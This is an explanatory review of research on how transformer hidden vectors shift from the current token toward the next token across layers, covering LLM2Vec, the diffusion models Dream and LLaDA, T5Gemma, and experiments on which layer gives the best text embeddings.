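Monea and colleagues tested whether predicting the next token and providing information to later positions interfere with each other. They inserted a placeholder after every token and had the model predict there, leaving the vector at the real token mainly to serve later positions. Those positions can read only the 64 most recent placeholders. Adding the placeholders lowered validation loss at all five model sizes, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion. A control with the same extra computation but without the separation achieved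 between half and about 70% of this improvement. The rest, about 0.02 at each size, is the best estimate of the effect of separation itself.

Copying shows why the vector at a position needs to retain information about tokens. If a text contains "musical chord" and later "musical" again, the model can predict "chord" by attending to a position whose previous token was "musical" and copying the token there. The vector at "chord" must supply both "musical", which it received through attention, and "chord", its own token.

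In an ordinary 12-layer transformer, Kim switched off the three heads that attended most to the previous token. Loss on tokens that the model could have copied with their help rose by 0.300 nats, compared with 0.018 when Kim switched off heads that attended little to the previous token. The model therefore uses information about the previous token, and a probe could still read it well at layer 10, where the probe's loss was 2.16 nats. By layer 12 the loss had risen to 3.98. Kim did not probe for the current token, but its probe loss should follow a similar pattern if the model keeps the token for the same purpose. No attention step reads the last layer's output, which could also explain why the current token becomes harder to read near the end in the models that Rizwan and colleagues tested.

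Models may even store information away from the output direction so that later positions can use it. Oskin converted what each attention step adds into token scores and measured the angle between these and the model's final scores. The angle was between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer, so attention mostly moves information that has little direct effect on the prediction.

To test whether this matters, Oskin rotated the attention values by 10 degrees towards the output direction. The loss rose 64 times as much as it did after a random rotation of the same size. This ratio was 84 at 20 degrees but fell to 16 at 40 degrees, where even a random rotation raised the loss substantially. At 10 degrees, the ratio was only 1.05 when each position kept its own rotated value instead of mixing it with others. Oskin concludes that the usual arrangement keeps attention from mixing the predictions of different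 positions.

The next-token objective does not strictly require this arrangement. When a penalty was added to push every layer's vector towards the final prediction, six of fifteen training runs produced usable models. Their average perplexity was 19.5, compared with 19.2 for ordinary models. In the models trained with the penalty, attention and feed-forward layers made very large contributions to the answer that almost cancelled each other.

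Oskin's models have tied embeddings, so storing the current token along its own embedding would also raise its score as the next token. If the model stores it in other directions, later positions can read it without that score going up. A vector could therefore turn away from its embedding because later positions still use the token's identity. But the rotation experiment moved all of a head's values at once, so it doesn't show where that identity is stored.

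## What happens when a decoder-only model is given two-way attention

A decoder-only model has both a left-to-right mask and a next-token target, and either could cause its vectors to move from the current token to the next. Researchers have removed the mask from trained decoder-only models, usually to get better representations of text, and some of these models still predict each token from the position before it. In those models, the vectors should still move towards the next token if the target causes the movement, but not if the mask does.

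### How LLM2Vec converts a model

BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2Vec*, converted four decoder-only models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters into text encoders, which turn a text into a vector for tasks such as search. Their method has three steps:

1. They remove the mask, so that every token can attend to every other. The weights stay the same.
2. They hide some of the tokens in Wikipedia text behind an underscore and train the model to fill them in. Training adjusts only small matrices added to the original weights. It takes 1,000 steps, or 100 minutes on one GPU for the larger models.
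3. They pass each sentence through the model twice, with different random parts of the network switched off. Training makes the two resulting sentence vectors similar to each other and different from those of other sentences.

The table shows how the first two steps affect three of the models. Chunking means grouping words into phrases. The text score is an average over 15 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), with each text represented by the average of its token vectors.

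| Model | Chunking: with mask | Without mask | After step 2 | Text score: with mask | Without mask | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | 86.1 | 76.5 | 90.5 | 33.0 | 30.3 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 88.2 | 78.2 | 91.6 | 45.8 | 38.2 | 48.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 | 85.7 | 91.2 | 43.0 | 50.1 | 53.9 |

Removing the mask made both LLaMA models worse until they had some training with two-way attention. Even without that training, Mistral lost little on chunking and improved on the text tasks. The third step raised the text scores further, to 52.4, 59.0 and 60.5.

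### Why LLM2Vec predicts one place ahead

If "good" is hidden in "That is good.", BERT predicts it from the position of the placeholder, while LLM2Vec predicts it from the position of "is", as the original model did. BehnamGhader and colleagues chose this to keep the new task as close as possible to the model's earlier training. After the conversion, the vector at "is" can also use information from later tokens, but it still has to predict the token that follows it.

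The chunking test uses the same shift. Each token in a converted model is represented by the vector one place to its left, so a classifier has to work out the role of "good" from the vector at "is". The converted models still scored higher than the original models, for which the classifier used each word's own vector. The vector at "is" must therefore contain a lot of information about "good". That information could lie in any direction, though, so the scores don't show that the vector resembles the embedding of "good".

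For three of the four models, training also follows BERT in leaving 10% of the selected tokens visible. When "good" is one of these visible tokens, the vector at "is" has to predict it, and attention can read it from the right. This rewards copying the next token, which a left-to-right model cannot do. We might therefore expect converted vectors to move towards the next token at least as much as before, but BehnamGhader and colleagues did not compare these vectors with token embeddings.

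### The same model with and without its mask

They did compare each model's vectors with and without the mask, before any training. They gave each model a random paragraph from Wikipedia and calculated, for every token and layer,

cos(h with mask, h without mask)

This cosine was low in almost all layers and at almost all positions in Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, but very high throughout Mistral-7B. The pattern was the same for other input paragraphs and other versions of Mistral-7B. BehnamGhader and colleagues show the cosines as heatmaps, without averages, so the exact size of the difference between the models is not known.

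Another test found that later tokens affect Mistral's vectors when the model can attend to them, so the high cosines probably don't mean that these tokens have no effect. The test uses 35 sets of three sentences that share an opening, such as "She loves to travel in summer", but end differently. Two of the endings mean nearly the same and the third does not. The test compares the vectors averaged over the shared opening only. With a left-to-right mask, these averages would be identical in all three sentences. Without it, Mistral's averages were more similar when the endings agreed, even before training.

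BehnamGhader and colleagues suspect that Mistral's original training included some two-way attention, for example over the first part of each text, but the company has not published the details. A direction shared by Mistral's token vectors could also raise its cosines, and there is no baseline from unrelated tokens to check this against.

With the mask in place, Mistral's vectors move from the current token to the next. If removing the mask really does hardly change the vectors, they should make the same move without it, which would bear on the cause of the drift. Repeating the measurements of Lys and colleagues on an unmasked Mistral would test this quickly, but no one appears to have published the result.

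### Two diffusion models with different targets

The masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream allow a more direct comparison, because both have two-way attention but predict hidden tokens from different positions. LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, predicts a hidden token from the vector at that token's own position. Dream predicts it from the vector one position earlier, as Qwen2.5-7B does when it predicts the next token. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025, *Dream 7B*) turned Qwen2.5-7B into Dream with 580 billion tokens of further training, and kept this shift to preserve what Qwen2.5 had learned about predicting tokens this way.

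*Steering Without Breaking* uses a logit lens to test how often a vector decodes to the token it is supposed to predict, taking Dream's shift into account. Halfway through generation, this happened for 97.6% of the tokens that were already visible in Dream's text. So the vector at "is" usually decoded to "good", even though "good" was already visible and Dream's training loss counts only hidden tokens. In LLaDA, agreement reached 100% by the end of generation, so the vector at "good" decoded to "good".

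With two-way attention in both models, vectors went to the next token in the model that predicts one place ahead and back to their own token in the model that predicts in place. This is the clearest evidence that the prediction target determines where a vector ends up.

Dream's result has two limits. Its vectors may go to the next token partly because its weights came from a next-token model, not only because diffusion training kept the shift. Agreement on visible tokens also fell to 66.4% at the last step, when almost nothing was hidden, so about a third of the vectors ended somewhere else. *Steering Without Breaking* attributes the fall to text with so few hidden tokens being unlike the text Dream was trained on.

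Predictions became readable abruptly at nearly the same relative depth in both models, about 80% of the way up, at layer 22 of 28 in Dream and layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA. These positions are approximate because the test covered only about every second layer.

### Does Dream keep Qwen2.5's pattern?

Dream's vectors change from layer to layer much as Qwen2.5's do, while LLaDA's early layers change its vectors little. Goel and colleagues skipped some of the layers that change the vectors least, to test whether a model needs them. Skipping a layer passes the vector on unchanged. They chose the layers with the highest cosine similarity between input and output, but never two in a row.

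The table shows how much of its original score each model kept, averaged over two maths tests and two programming tests.

| Model | 2 layers skipped | 4 layers skipped | 6 layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 102% | 93% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 85% | 43% | 5% |
| Dream-7B-Instruct | 85% | 29% | 4% |
| Dream-7B-base | 78% | 65% | 17% |

LLaDA's tolerance for skipped layers depends partly on which layers are skipped. When Goel and colleagues skipped six layers at random, LLaDA kept 77% of its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only 36% of its score on HumanEval, a programming test.

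They conclude that diffusion training made Dream somewhat more tolerant than Qwen2.5, because Dream-7B-base lost less at four and six layers. But this compares a base model with one trained to follow instructions. Dream-7B-Instruct, the closer match, did worse than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at four layers and about the same at six. On this test, Dream still behaves largely like Qwen2.5, the model it was built from.

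Goel and colleagues also compared the vectors of neighbouring tokens within a layer. In the lower half of LLaDA, the cosine between them was above 0.9, while in Dream and Qwen2.5 the vectors changed much more from token to token. A cosine above 0.9 means an angle of less than 26 degrees. If two neighbours have embeddings at right angles, their vectors cannot both be within 32 degrees of their own embeddings, because the three angles would add up to less than 90 degrees. At least some of LLaDA's vectors have therefore probably moved away from their embeddings in the layers that change them least. This limit doesn't apply to neighbours that are both still hidden, because they start from the same placeholder.

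Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) used a different method and got a less simple result for Dream. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, they estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributes to its answer, kept the 1,000 strongest, and calculated the average layer of these contributions. They also tested DiffuLLaMA, a diffusion model that started from LLaMA-2.

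| Task | Qwen2.5 | Dream | LLaMA-2 | DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the right person in a short story | 17.5 | 20.4 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Give a year later than one in the prompt | 18.7 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Combine numbers to reach a target | 16.5 | 4.8 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Fill in a missing phrase | 13.7 | 3.8 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

On the last two tasks, which depend on the whole sequence, the important contributions moved to much earlier layers. On the story task, where the earlier text is enough, they moved slightly later. Even on the story task, Dream and Qwen2.5 shared only about 320 of their 1,000 strongest connections, and on the number task they shared about 16. Kong and colleagues used only examples that both models solved, which made up a fifth of the total for the number task.

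These averages show which layers matter for an answer, not how close a vector is to any embedding. Dream can keep its parent model's target and rate of change from layer to layer while using different layers for a task.

### T5Gemma removes the target as well

LLM2Vec and Dream remove the causal mask but keep the prediction target one place ahead. Google's T5Gemma models remove both from the encoder. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues, 2025) copies the weights of Gemma 2 into an encoder and a decoder and gives the encoder two-way attention. When the two stacks are the same size, the decoder's new cross-attention starts as a copy of its self-attention. In the main version of the further training, the encoder reads the first half of a text and the decoder predicts the second half, so no encoder position has its own prediction target.

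The conversion improved the representations, as measured by scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Each model was fine-tuned in full on these tests, with a classifier placed on the vector of the last input token. The score rose from 75.5 for Gemma 2 2B to 88.1 for the encoder made from it, and from 82.5 to 91.4 for the 9B version.

A 2B model whose encoder kept the left-to-right mask averaged 45.6 on general benchmarks, compared with 49.7 with two-way attention and 47.9 for the original Gemma 2. After instruction tuning, the averages were 41.7 with the left-to-right mask, 46.4 with two-way attention and 39.0 for Gemma 2. Two-way attention therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the improvement over Gemma 2 after tuning.

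None of these scores shows where the encoder's vectors go, and no one appears to have published a layer-by-layer comparison with Gemma 2. It would be a valuable one, because the 2B encoder began with the same 26 layers in which Lys and colleagues located the switch to the next token at around layer 17. The measurement could work as follows:

1. Run the same text through Gemma 2 2B, through Gemma 2 2B with its mask removed but no further training, and through the T5Gemma encoder.
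2. At every layer, compare each vector with the embeddings of its own token and the next one, using cosines and top-5 matches. Subtract the average cosine to random tokens, separately for each model and layer, and leave out the start marker.
3. Replace some next tokens with unlikely words and repeat the comparison.

The last step is necessary because two-way attention lets a vector copy the next token instead of predicting it. If "purple" replaces "good" after "is", a vector that moves towards "purple" is copying, while one that still moves towards "good" is predicting.

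If the encoder's vectors stay near their own tokens above layer 17, removing the next-token target was enough to undo the switch to the next token. If they still move to the next token, the starting weights matter more than the new training. Comparing this encoder with the one that kept its causal mask would separate the effect of the mask from that of the target, because neither encoder has a target at its own positions.

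Zhang and colleagues note in *T5Gemma 2* that the first T5Gemma has separate embeddings for its encoder and decoder. Its encoder's vectors should therefore be compared with the encoder's own embedding matrix. In T5Gemma 2, the encoder and decoder share one matrix, which makes the two stacks easier to compare, but the decoder's training can also change the encoder's embeddings.

### Middle layers as text representations

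If the last-layer vectors of a decoder-only model are close to the next token, they may be poor summaries of the text before it. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 MTEB tasks. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle of the stack.

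The middle layers' advantage over the last layer held across all the architectures tested, including BERT, so the next-token target cannot be the whole reason for it. BERT's last layer also prepares a prediction, but of a hidden token at its own position. Two-way attention doesn't remove the advantage: in *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), the best middle layer of an LLM2Vec model beat the last layer by at least 2%, even though LLM2Vec's third step trains the model to represent whole sentences. A last layer that specialises in any training task may be less useful for others.

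BERT and decoder-only models differed more in how their vectors spread out. Skean and colleagues measured this with an entropy calculated from the dot products between all the token vectors in a text:

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The pᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products, divided by their sum. For two perpendicular vectors of equal length, both pᵢ are ½ and the entropy is 0.69. For two identical vectors, the pᵢ are 1 and 0, and the entropy is 0. Entropy fell sharply in the middle layers of the decoder-only Pythia-410M but stayed high in all layers of BERT.

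They interpret the dip as compression, in which the model discards details it doesn't need, and attribute it to next-token training. An image model trained to predict one patch after another showed the same dip, while image models with other objectives did not. But sequential prediction also uses a causal mask, so this comparison cannot show whether the dip comes from the mask or the prediction target.

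The dip could also come from a few very long vectors. If one of two perpendicular vectors is 100 times as long as the other, the entropy is about 0.001, even though the two tokens are as easy to tell apart as they would be with vectors of equal length. Extreme values like those in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B could have this effect, so low entropy in the middle layers doesn't prove that token identity is lost there.

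The best layer also depends on the task. In *LLM-based Embeddings*, Zhang and colleagues split long documents in two and tried to match the first part of each document to the second, using the average of the token vectors at one layer. Matching worked best in the earliest layers, then got worse and only partly recovered in later layers. They also cite an earlier finding that the best single layer for sentences tends to be about 85% of the way up the model.

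The last layer can perform worse without losing information about the text. *Steering Without Breaking* trained a linear classifier to distinguish positive from negative film reviews using each layer's averaged vectors. In Dream, accuracy peaked at 98.2% in layer 17 and was still 98.0% in the last layer. In LLaDA, it peaked at 98.1% and was 97.9% in the last layer. Most MTEB tasks compare vectors directly, so a strong component for predicting tokens can distort the result, whereas a trained classifier can learn to ignore that component.
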